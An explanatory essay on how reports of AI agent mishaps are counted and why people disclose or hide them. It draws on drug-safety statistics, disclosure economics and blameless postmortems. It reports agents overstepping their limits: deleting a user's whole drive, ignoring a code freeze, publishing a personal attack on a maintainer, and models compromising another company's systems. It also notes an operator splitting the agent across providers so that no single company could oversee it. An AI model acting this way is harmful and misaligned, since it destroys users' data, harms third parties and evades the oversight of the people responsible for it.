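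Several news reports pointed out that the count had nearly doubled from June to July. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) also included the researchers' warning that posts on X give only a partial picture. The daily rate was 10.0 incidents in the last month of the original study, 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July. July was therefore about level with late winter, and it looked like a surge because June was so low. The alarming reading of these counts assumes that the chance of an incident being reported stayed the same. So does the argument that agents must have improved because their use has grown a good deal since March while incidents have not.

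There are reasons to think it didn't. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that models in an OpenAI security test compromised another AI company's systems that summer, and that developers then found similar undisclosed incidents. People who have just read about runaway agents are more likely to take a screenshot when their own agent does something odd. Nobody has measured how much this affected the Observatory's count.

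### Real cases or anecdotes?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend their method mainly by pointing to the weaknesses of laboratory tests. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and researchers can write scenarios that practically invite bad behaviour. Posts by ordinary users avoid both problems. Outsiders can also collect them within minutes and without a company's permission, whereas databases that rely on the news may take weeks or months to add a case.

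The year before, a team at the AI Security Institute, which also funds the Observatory, had warned against relying on striking examples. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, mostly in the laboratory, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers had noted down the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would turn up by chance.

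The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast for teaching sign language to apes, but he ended the excitement by documenting every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The full record showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Once the impressive examples could be compared with all the other interactions, Nim's apparent use of language mostly disappeared.

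Like "water bird", a viral screenshot of an agent "lying" gets shared because it is striking, while nobody shares the thousands of uneventful sessions around it. Users can also prompt an agent to produce the behavior they hope to see. In several of the study's examples, the evidence includes something the agent admitted when its user confronted it. In one, an agent had recommended a particular software design and later told its user that the advice came from a "control bias". Without that admission, the case is just a piece of technical advice, and an agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence.

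The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they are largely about different claims. Posts on X are fairly good evidence that an agent caused damage, but poor evidence of its motive. If a user's files are gone and the log contains the command that deleted them, researchers don't need a control group to conclude that an agent deleted the files. To conclude that the agent was covertly pursuing a goal of its own, they need to rule out more ordinary explanations, which requires the controls and baselines that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede much of this, writing that misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may better explain the more serious harms in their data, such as deleted databases.

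### What drug regulators do with volunteered reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The regulator can't verify every report, and it doesn't know how many patients had the same reaction and kept quiet. Analysts therefore don't try to calculate a rate from the reports. They compare the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for all the others, often using the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

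PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction being studied, and *b* is the number of all other reports about that drug. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. A ratio of 1 means the reaction makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for the rest. The British researchers who set out the method in 2001 investigated a drug and reaction when the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and a statistical test indicated that chance was an unlikely explanation.

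The same calculation would work for agents. With invented numbers:

| | Reports of deleted data | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other agents | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Deletions make up 20 per cent of the reports about Agent A and 8 per cent of the reports about its rivals, so the ratio is 2.5. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many runs there were. If Agent A had twice as many users, or if its users were twice as willing to post about every kind of failure, all the numbers in its row would double and the ratio would still be 2.5.

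The ratio can be calculated without knowing how much Agent A is used because it only compares the agent's deletions with its other failures. A high ratio may therefore mean that the agent often deletes data or that it makes unusually few other mistakes. An agent that deletes data half as often as its rivals but makes a tenth as many other mistakes would have a high ratio.

Publicity distorts this ratio because it changes how willing people are to report one kind of failure in one product. Suppose a famous deletion by Agent A prompts 60 more of its users to post about deletions they would otherwise not have reported. Agent A now has 100 deletion reports out of 260, and its ratio rises to 4.8, although the agent has not changed. If the famous case instead involves a rival and prompts 200 more deletion reports about the other agents, Agent A's ratio drops to 0.86, which hides a real warning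 sign.

Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports about a drug, an effect that drug-safety researchers call notoriety bias. In New Zealand in 2007 and 2008, the maker of a thyroid medicine changed its inactive ingredients but not its active one, and newspapers and television covered patients' complaints. The regulator had received only a handful of reports about the drug in the previous three decades, but it then received more than a thousand in about a year and a half.

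The Observatory could probably publish ratios of this kind, since its method for merging duplicates already uses the product and the type of action. The ratios would be more informative than a monthly total if readers treated them as regulators do, as a reason to investigate. A regulator who finds a high ratio can use prescription data and medical records to find out how many people took the drug and what happened to them, but researchers who study agents have very little comparable data.

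### Estimating the failures nobody listed

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't see, called capture-recapture, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their records. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a tenth of the next catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For two lists of incidents, the estimate is:

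total ≈ (number on list 1 × number on list 2) ÷ number on both

If one list has 200 mishaps, another has 100, and 20 appear on both, the estimate is 1,000.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a mishap no more or less likely to be on the other, and that every mishap has some chance of getting onto each list. AI incident databases meet neither condition because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, they draw heavily or exclusively on news reports. Suppose there were 1,000 mishaps and journalists covered 100 of them. If two databases each independently picked up 60 of those 100, about 36 would appear on both. The formula would then give an estimate of 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100, which matches the number of mishaps journalists covered but misses the other 900. Greater overlap between the databases would make them look more complete.

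Some lists also count news coverage of other lists as incidents. The OECD's monitor, which classifies news stories automatically, has an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry comes from a press story about the Observatory's July count of incidents.

It would make more sense to compare the Observatory, which starts from posts, with the AI Incident Database, which starts mainly from the news. The database added 148 incidents of all kinds from the start of May to the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), while the Observatory counted 306 in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of their cases.

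Even these two lists are not independent, because viral posts become news, as Yue's and Lemkin's did. This increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so a calculation based on them would probably give a minimum rather than the total. It would also miss mishaps that could never reach either list, such as those a company forbids its engineers to discuss. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in its numbers is partly due to increased media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents.

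### Who has the denominators

The companies that run the models are best placed to know how many agent runs there are, and a few have published some data on this. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, a period that covers the whole X study. Those sessions must be a sample, because they come to fewer than two per person in half a year, and Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week. The sample is useful for learning what people do with agents, but it doesn't show how many runs there were, so it can't be used to turn the X study's count of reports into a rate per run.

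Anthropic does report that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. If agent runs doubled between the first and last months of the X study, the 4.9-fold rise in incidents would be only about 2.5-fold per run, before any allowance for changes in reporting. This estimate is crude, because the periods don't match exactly and a project where an agent ran once counts the same as one where agents work all day. Runs could well have grown much more than twofold.

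The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's data, that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls agents make through the company's public interface. The Observatory's reports also come mostly from software developers, partly because developers use agents so much. Their large share of the reports doesn't show that agents are more dangerous in software than in, say, accounting.

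According to AI vendor Darwin's summary of the same research, 80 per cent of actions come from agents with some safeguard, 73 per cent appear to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent are irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would include 8,000 that nobody could undo. If nearly everything agents do is reversible, most of their failures are probably mundane ones that users correct and forget, and very few of those will appear on X.

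OpenAI has come closest to publishing both the number of agent failures and the number of runs that produced them. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of its own staff's coding-agent runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is no more than about one alert per 10,000 runs, though the rate depends on what the monitor can detect, and OpenAI's engineers are not typical users. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, as well as others they had not reported even though they build agents for a living and had an internal channel for reporting problems.

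Companies also know of far more cases than they describe in public. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Not all of these are agent mishaps in the sense used here, and investigators may dismiss many of them. Still, the number is far larger than the Observatory's running total of 1,664 a few weeks earlier.

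Even if every large developer published its figures, they would leave out freely downloadable models that people run on their own computers, because no company counts those runs. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were built to operate in unconstrained environments. They argue that incident reporting independent of the developers is urgent partly because of this gap. Such reporting would help people learn about failures that developers can't see, although researchers still wouldn't know how many runs those failures came from.

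### What a reader can safely conclude

A single good report can establish that a failure is possible. One user in the X study told Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to clear a cache, and it ran a delete command on the user's entire D: drive, destroying years of photographs and client work. If the record is authentic, it shows that an agent with that much access can do this, however many other caches agents have cleared without trouble. When a report includes the trace, an investigator can often also work out how the failure happened, for example whether the agent misread the instruction or got the folder path wrong.

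Reports are also a good source of ideas for tests. An engineer can give an agent the same instruction 200 times on a disposable machine and count how often it chooses the wrong folder. Because the engineer knows the number of runs, this gives a true failure rate, though only for that agent, instruction and setup. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with Yue's inbox.

Public reports can't support a claim such as "one run in a thousand goes wrong", and they are nearly as bad for ranking vendors. A product with ten times as many users as its rival and half the failure rate will attract five times as many reports if users of both are equally willing to post. A company whose customers are mostly developers active on X will look worse than one that sells to banks, whose staff may not be allowed to post. For the same reason, a lack of reports isn't evidence that an agent is safe.

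Trends are harder to judge. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reasonably propose using sudden spikes as an alarm. If reports of deleted files about one product rise tenfold in the two days after an update, its use is unlikely to have risen as much, and the vendor should investigate at once, first checking whether one viral post prompted the others. Over several months, use and reporting habits can both change enough to explain a rise or hide one, so a chart of monthly totals is very weak evidence of whether agents are becoming more or less reliable.

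People who disclose a mishap can make their reports more useful by saying how many similar tasks the agent has done. "It deleted the wrong folder" is less informative than "it deleted the wrong folder once in about 400 similar tasks, on the first day I let it work outside the test directory." Researchers could not simply average such figures, because people with 400 uneventful tasks have nothing to report and would be left out. But the more detailed report still gives other users an idea of how long an agent can work well before it fails, and of what had changed when it did.

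## What people gain and lose by admitting a mishap

An engineer who reports that an agent deleted the wrong folder once in about 400 tasks helps other users and gets little in return. How many people make such reports depends on what they expect to gain and lose from doing so.

### The calculation

Let *g* be what a person gains by admitting a mishap, such as credit for honesty or a quicker fix from the vendor. Let *c* be what the admission costs them, which may include embarrassment, lost customers and, in some jobs, dismissal. Let *s* be the benefit to everybody else. A purely self-interested person admits the mishap when *g* exceeds *c*. Taking everyone together, the admission is worth making when *g* + *s* exceeds *c*. People therefore disclose too little whenever

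g < c < g + s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer who admits a mishap gains 2 and loses 10, while other people gain 50. Admitting it leaves the engineer 8 worse off and everyone together 42 better off. A self-interested engineer would keep quiet, but it would take only modest altruism to decide otherwise. Someone who values a benefit to strangers at 16 per cent of a benefit to themselves would break even, since 0.16 × 50 = 8.

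Silence is also a gamble, because the story may come out anyway and do more damage than a confession would have done. Let *q* be the chance of that and *L* the loss if it happens. Silence then costs *q* × *L* on average, while admitting the mishap costs *c* − *g* for certain, so admitting pays when

q > (c − g) ÷ L

If the harm to the engineer from exposure is 30, telling the story first is the better choice when the chance of exposure is above 8 ÷ 30, or about 0.27. An engineer who thinks the story has a one-in-three chance of getting out is therefore better off telling it first, even if they care only about themselves.

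The value of *q* varies widely between mishaps. Jer Crane's customers had lost their bookings and were bound to ask why, so his *q* was close to 1. Nobody but Summer Yue needed to know what had happened to her inbox, so hers was close to 0. Self-interest is therefore a stronger reason to report mishaps that other people can already see than mishaps that only the user knows about.

People can also miscalculate. An engineer who expects to lose 15 by admitting a mishap, when the real loss would be 10, will admit it only if *q* is above 0.43. If *q* is between 0.27 and 0.43, that engineer stays silent even though admitting the mishap would be better for them.

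### Why silence doesn't look like guilt

A well-known argument in economics, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of in 1981, implies that keeping quiet about failures should not protect a company. Suppose every company that runs agents has a safety score from 0 to 100, which it can publish for free and can't fake, and suppose customers know this. Customers might first assume that a silent company is average, with a score of 50. Companies above 50 would then publish their scores to show that they are better. The companies still silent would now average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until only the very worst companies have no reason to publish, and customers can infer that a silent company is one of them.

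Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why this often fails. The argument assumes that customers know every company has a score. If only a fraction *p* of companies have one, and outsiders can't tell which, a company with a bad score can hide among those with none. When scores are spread evenly, companies publish only if they score above

100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))

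A sensible customer also assigns this score to a silent company. When *p* is 1, the threshold is 0, as in Grossman and Milgrom's result. When half of the companies have a score, the threshold is about 41, so a company that scores 10 can say nothing and be treated as a 41. Even when 90 per cent have one, the threshold is 24.

Agent mishaps are much closer to Dye's case. Outsiders seldom know whether an engineer ran an agent last month, let alone whether it deleted anything. A clean record is also hard to prove because that would require complete logs of every run, so careful users can't easily distinguish themselves from those who had mishaps and kept quiet.

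Suppose 10 engineers out of 100 have had a serious mishap and all of them keep quiet. A stranger who knows the overall rate will see a 10 per cent chance that any particular engineer is hiding one, which does little harm to that engineer's reputation. If five of the ten confess, the chance for each remaining engineer falls to about 5 per cent, so the five who are still hiding a mishap look better.

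### What happens to people who admit errors

Nobody seems to have measured how admitting an agent mishap affects a career. The closest evidence is about scientists, companies and people in psychology experiments. It mostly favours admission, but it has a large gap where *q* is small.

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding and had blogged about it. Some imagined that the finding was their own, and others that it was a prominent finding by someone else. In half of the scenarios, the original scientist then posted that they seemed to have been wrong, and in the other half that they still believed the effect was real. Participants rated the damage to that scientist's reputation on 15 items, each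 from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage.

Participants judging another scientist gave an average score of 2.09 if the scientist admitted the error and a harsher 2.38 if not. The admission mainly improved opinions of how the scientist had done the original study, and didn't significantly affect whether people wanted to work with the scientist. Participants who imagined that the finding was their own expected an average score of 2.87, whereas those judging somebody else gave 2.24. People apparently expect others to judge them more harshly than others really do, which is the mistake that keeps an engineer silent at a *q* of 0.35. However, participants only reported how they would judge a colleague, and may have described how they ought to react.

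The participants were mostly psychologists, many of whom found the study through Twitter, and the scenarios were hypothetical. A more serious limit here is that the failure was already public in every version, so the study compares admitting an error with denying it. That comparison applies much better to Amjad Masad, who had to answer a Replit customer's public complaint, than to Yue, who could have said nothing.

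Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 researchers. Respondents cared more about how a scientist pursued knowledge and responded to new evidence than about whether the original result was true. Colleagues will probably judge a safety researcher who reports a failure in the same way. Customers may not judge an engineer that way, because they pay for a working database and have less reason to admire a frank account of how it was lost.

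In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied 667 retracted papers and 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by the same 1,737 authors. They matched each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had attracted citations at nearly the same pace. If a retraction makes readers doubt an author's other work, citations to the earlier papers should fall behind citations to their matches.

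After a retraction, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year. Authors who had reported the error themselves suffered no significant loss, but for those who had not, the loss reached 12.5 per cent after five years or more. The retracted paper itself lost more than 80 per cent of its citations whether or not its authors had reported the error.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that authors may report mainly innocent errors. Readers do seem to care about the kind of error. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an analysis in which authors lost 10 per cent of the citations to their other work after a retraction, and 20 per cent if it involved misconduct. Some of the apparent reward for honesty may therefore come from the mistake being forgivable.

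The study applies best to safety researchers, whose colleagues must likewise decide whether one error casts doubt on everything else the researcher has written. Most engineers have no comparable public record, so a prospective employer who searches for an engineer's name may find only the mishap.

### Breaking your own bad news

Public relations researchers call it "stealing thunder" when people or organisations reveal their own bad news before someone else does. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation, or about a doctor who had failed to care for a patient properly. They learned of it either from the culprit or from a third party.

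People who disclosed their own mishaps seemed more trustworthy, credible and expert, but the differences were small. The correlations were 0.13, 0.09 and 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the experiment the researchers describe most fully, trustworthiness rose from 3.76 to 4.75 out of 9 when the politician confessed, and to about 5.7 when he also explained why he was confessing or how he had found the problem. Across all six experiments, such explanations increased trust but did not make the person seem more expert. Explanations would therefore help an engineer who mainly fears looking incompetent less than one who fears looking dishonest.

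These experiments compare confessing with being exposed by somebody else, not with a mishap that stays secret. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues do cite a relevant finding that people who confess seem more credible when nobody was likely to find out. The gain *g* may therefore rise as *q* falls, which would give people in Yue's position some benefit from a confession that nobody could have forced. But the audience has to notice that the confession was voluntary, and Ahmed, writing about Yue's own post, described her as "being caught out".

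The effect of disclosing a crisis depends on the company's earlier reputation. In *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, companies that disclosed their own crisis kept more trust if they had been well regarded beforehand. *Softening the blow* (2013) reports that disclosing a crisis, rather than having others expose it, considerably helped companies without a good reputation but made no difference for those with one. The findings are compatible because the first study compares well-regarded companies with badly regarded ones, while the second compares disclosure with exposure for the same kind of company. A respected company may end up with more trust whatever it does, while a less respected one has more to gain by speaking first. An unknown start-up whose agent has damaged a customer's data is probably closer to the less respected company.

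Admitting a failure also works less well when it looks like a tactic. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (2003), mock jurors were more lenient towards a defendant whose own lawyer raised the damaging evidence first, but this advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told them what the defence was doing. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) describes a similar limit for companies' announcements, which worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the company meant to persuade them. A founder who describes how a database was wiped and then links to the company's new backup product will probably get less credit for candour.

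An older experiment suggests that a blunder can even make people better liked, if they otherwise seem competent. In *The Effect of a Pratfall on Interpersonal Attractiveness* (1966), Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd played 48 male students a recording of someone trying out for a quiz team. The candidate answered either 92 or 30 per cent of the questions correctly, and in some versions spilled coffee over himself at the end. The spill raised the excellent candidate's average liking score from 20.8 to 30.2, but lowered the mediocre candidate's from 17.8 to −2.5.

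This finding applies poorly to a director of alignment who loses control of an agent. Spilling coffee is unrelated to how well a person answers quiz questions, whereas letting an agent loose on an inbox bears directly on a safety researcher's judgement. Aronson and his colleagues also measured how much people liked the candidate, and people can like someone without trusting them with a production system. The drop in liking for the mediocre candidate is the more useful warning, since most people who have a mishap don't have a reputation for brilliance to protect them.

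### When a failure pays

For some people *g* is larger than *c* from the start. A good failure story brings followers, speaking invitations and sometimes customers, so people have a reason to publish it that has little to do with how much others can learn. Two invented mishaps show the effect:

| | Dramatic mishap | Dull mishap |
|---|---|---|
| Private gain, *g* | 15 | 1 |
| Private cost, *c* | 10 | 10 |
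| Benefit to others, *s* | 5 | 40 |
| Self-interested choice | Publish | Keep quiet |
| Net benefit to everyone, *g* + *s* − *c* | 10 | 31 |

The public is more likely to hear about a dramatic mishap, such as an agent insulting a customer in verse, than a dull one, such as a default setting that lets an agent overwrite its own backups, even though news about the backups would do more good. Journalists add to the imbalance. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that incident databases built on news reports tend to favour novel, emotive or human-interest cases and to miss technical ones.

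The same incentive affects what people include in a single post. An agent's grovelling apology attracts readers without harming the writer, while a list of the permissions the writer had granted the agent attracts almost nobody and invites criticism.

Companies that sell safeguards for agents profit from alarm more directly, because each frightening case helps advertise their products. In a small example, two commenters promoted their own agent software under The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib whom an agent attacked in February 2026. One described guardrails that no personality setting could override, and the other described a system that holds every important action until a human approves it.

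Their diagnosis was reasonable, since little more than a text file seems to have restrained the agent. But the person running it had told it to answer people without asking permission first, and someone who gives that instruction might well switch off an approval step. Even if a seller's warning is true, commercial interest gives the seller a reason not to ask whether the product would have helped.

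Others may have tried to make money from the case more crudely. Somebody created a cryptocurrency token named after the agent within an hour or two of the story spreading on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Shambaugh thinks it was probably opportunists with no connection to the agent.

### The nearest human takes the blame

What a person loses by admitting a mishap, *c*, depends partly on how readers divide the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone, she argues, protects the technology's reputation because the blame falls on the nearest person, even if they had little control over what went wrong.

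One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft when they suddenly had to fly it by hand. Years of automated flight had given them little practice at this, yet much of the public discussion attributed the crash to bad pilots.

People who admit a mishap with an agent are often told that they lacked skill, as Yue was when a developer asked whether she had made a rookie mistake. One can test this criticism against Elish's idea by asking whether a competent user could have prevented the harm with what was known at the time. Yue could have withheld permission to delete mail, but she could hardly have known that only certain wordings would stop the agent.

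Jason Lemkin had less control, since he could only tell Replit's agent to respect the code freeze. Crane is in between, because he could have kept a recent backup elsewhere but didn't decide where Railway kept the others. Both companies changed their products soon after the complaints, which suggests that the customers' lack of skill wasn't the whole problem.

Elish's idea fits agent users less well than it fits pilots. An airline pilot doesn't choose the autopilot or decide what it can control, but someone who installs an agent at home decides both. Users can therefore deserve much of the blame. Still, a reply that only tells them to "be more competent" is a mistake, because it doesn't give other users a specific step to take, such as "don't give it permission to delete." Readers who already think they are competent will also conclude that the story doesn't apply to them.

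Scornful replies discourage the most useful kind of report. People who describe their own permission settings and missing backups give critics evidence for calling them incompetent, so it is rational for anyone who expects scorn to complain only about the vendor.

### The operator who came forward without a name

All of these people mainly harmed themselves or their own businesses, but the person behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh had to decide whether to come forward after it had harmed somebody else. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code, which offered only a minor performance improvement, according to Willison. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, responded with a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

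The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the project as a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. By the operator's account, they supervised it mostly with replies five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned someone's comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional".

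The operator also published the agent's "soul" file, a plain-text description of its personality that OpenClaw gives to the model. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around safety training. Shambaugh found this absence the most remarkable thing about the file. It is probably also the most useful part of the disclosure, because it gives other users with similarly combative files a reason to reread them.

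The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. But the statement came without a name or any activity logs, and it didn't explain why the agent had kept running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh had to work from indirect evidence. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had written long posts faster than a person could have researched them. The operator's statement contained curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes, while the agent's posts had straight apostrophes and the usual marks of machine-written prose, which suggests that the operator had not written them. From clues like these, Shambaugh put odds on three explanations, each of which would teach other users something different:

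| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | What other users could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack by itself | 75% | Review what an agent publishes, and check its personality file |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | Very little about reliability, since a person used an agent to harass someone |
| A human wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | Nothing about how agents behave |

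Even if the agent acted by itself, the cause remains uncertain. The operator may have written the combative lines, or the agent may have added them, since OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator could not tell Shambaugh when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Other users should write milder files if a human wrote the line, but stop agents from editing those files if the agent wrote it. A dated history of the file would probably have shown who did.

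The operator's account came without a name or logs. An anonymous operator could still have published the logs with private details removed, and they would have been more useful than a name for working out the cause. But a named person can answer follow-up questions and has something to lose by lying. Without either, Shambaugh had to allow for the possibility that the operator had made up the whole account, including the soul file. The AI Incident Database still lists an "unknown deployer" and an unknown language model, so a reader can't find out which model produced the attack when given that file.

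Staying anonymous was nevertheless an understandable choice. Giving a name would have exposed the operator to angry strangers and possibly to a legal claim, so *c* was far higher than it was for Yue. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. Readers are better off with an anonymous statement than with none, but the operator got little credit for making one. The victim had already told the story, so the operator wasn't the first to disclose it, and commenters mocked the phrase "social experiment".

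The calculation also leaves out what may be owed to a person the agent has harmed. It counts Shambaugh's interest in an explanation as part of *s*, along with the benefit to strangers who might learn from the case. Most people would say he was owed the explanation even if nobody else could learn from it. He got a partial account and an apology he considered half-hearted. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then went quiet.

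## How blameless postmortems work and what agents change

The operator behind the attack on Shambaugh withheld their name and the logs, probably for fear of the response. Software companies have long had a similar problem with engineers, who may keep quiet about a mistake that could get them fired. Many companies now hold blameless postmortems, which punish nobody and so lower *c*, what a person loses by admitting a mistake, at least inside the company.

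### From accident research to software

Engineers borrowed the idea of blameless postmortems from research on accidents in medicine and aviation. James Reason (2000), a psychologist, contrasted blaming a careless person for an error with accepting that people err and examining why the system let the error do harm. He cited aviation maintenance, where investigators judged about 90 per cent of quality lapses blameless.

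Sidney Dekker argued in *Just culture* (2008) that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors rather than from making them. An engineer who wipes the wrong server does so by accident, so the threat of a penalty does little to prevent it. But the engineer can choose whether to report the error, and the same threat makes silence more attractive.

John Allspaw of Etsy, an online marketplace, brought this argument to software in a 2012 essay, which he reposted on his site, Kitchen Soap (2013). He wanted engineers to be able to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Logs record what the engineers did and when, and some of the effects they saw, but only the engineers can supply the rest. Engineers who expect a reprimand leave out details, so managers don't learn how people really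 do the work. The conditions that led to the failure remain, and eventually lead to another one involving someone else.

Allspaw also distinguished between "first stories" and "second stories". A first story treats human error as the cause and ends with what the engineer should have done. A second story explains why the action made sense to the engineer at the time. Perhaps two servers had almost identical names, which somebody can fix.

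### The procedure

Google's chapter on postmortems turns these principles into a routine. Combined with Allspaw's list, it gives roughly seven steps:

1. The team agrees in advance which events require a postmortem. Google lists data loss of any kind, user-visible downtime above a threshold, slow recovery and failures that monitoring missed, among others. With a fixed list, an embarrassed team can't decide afterwards that its own failure was too small to count.
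2. Someone assembles a timeline from logs, messages and memory.
3. Everyone involved explains what they knew and expected at each point. The writer assumes that they meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.
4. The team looks for contributing causes, usually several, and keeps asking why until it reaches something it can change.
5. Each corrective action gets an owner and a priority.
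6. Senior engineers review the draft, checking among other things whether it records the key data and assesses the damage fully.
7. The team circulates the postmortem as widely as is useful and stores it where others can find it.

Some companies go further and reward candour. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes. Thousands of colleagues applauded him and he received two small cash bonuses, although the recognition was partly for reversing the release so quickly. At Etsy, staff emailed colleagues about their own mistakes so that others could avoid them, as the company's Chad Dickerson explained in *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*.

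### Just culture and the three-way test

"Blameless" describes how a team investigates and writes up a failure. An employer still has to decide what to do about someone who let an agent run unchecked on customer records for fun. "Just culture" is a rule for that decision, and it treats honest error, risky habit and recklessness differently.

In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), the engineer and lawyer David Marx explains the rule with driving examples. A driver who drifts over the speed limit without noticing has made a human error. One who takes a shortcut believing it is safe enough shows at-risk behaviour, and a drunk driver is reckless. The responses in the table follow *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, a review of just culture in healthcare. The agent examples are invented.

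| Behaviour | What the person believed | Usual response | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Did not realise they were doing it | Redesign the system | Pasting the production password into a test setup |
| At-risk behaviour | Thought the risk was small or justified | Coaching | Turning off approval requests after weeks without trouble |
| Reckless behaviour | Knew the risk was serious and unjustified | Possible discipline | Giving an agent patients' only records after watching it delete similar files |

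The *Just Culture Guide* (2017) turns the distinction into three questions. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, did the benefit justify the risk? If not, did the person honestly but mistakenly believe that the risk was insignificant or justifiable? A yes to the last question points to at-risk behaviour, and a no points to recklessness.

Marx argues that the outcome should not affect how an employer responds. If two engineers turn off approval requests for the same reason and only one loses a database, both should get the same coaching. An employer who waits for damage before objecting punishes bad luck and misses the chance to learn from near misses.

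People often disagree about where a case belongs. *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 449 health professionals, managers and community representatives in Spain classified video cases. Participants matched the researchers' classifications 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with about a third expected from random guessing among three categories. Agreement was highest for recklessness, at 67.4 per cent. The researchers' answers are not an objective standard, so the result shows disagreement rather than error.

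This supports Dekker's main point, that culpability is a judgment people make afterwards and not a property of the act. He therefore asks who should have the power to make that judgment. In a company, the person making it might be a manager who also approved the agent's permissions and would benefit from a finding that the engineer was reckless.

### The evidence on fear, and on repeats

The classic evidence that fear suppresses reporting comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). Edmondson predicted that better-led hospital units would make fewer drug errors, but the results at first seemed to show the opposite. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately rated their unit and its nurse manager.

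The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting both errors that harmed patients and errors that could have. Units that rated their manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson's explanation was that staff in those units were more willing to report errors, not that they made more.

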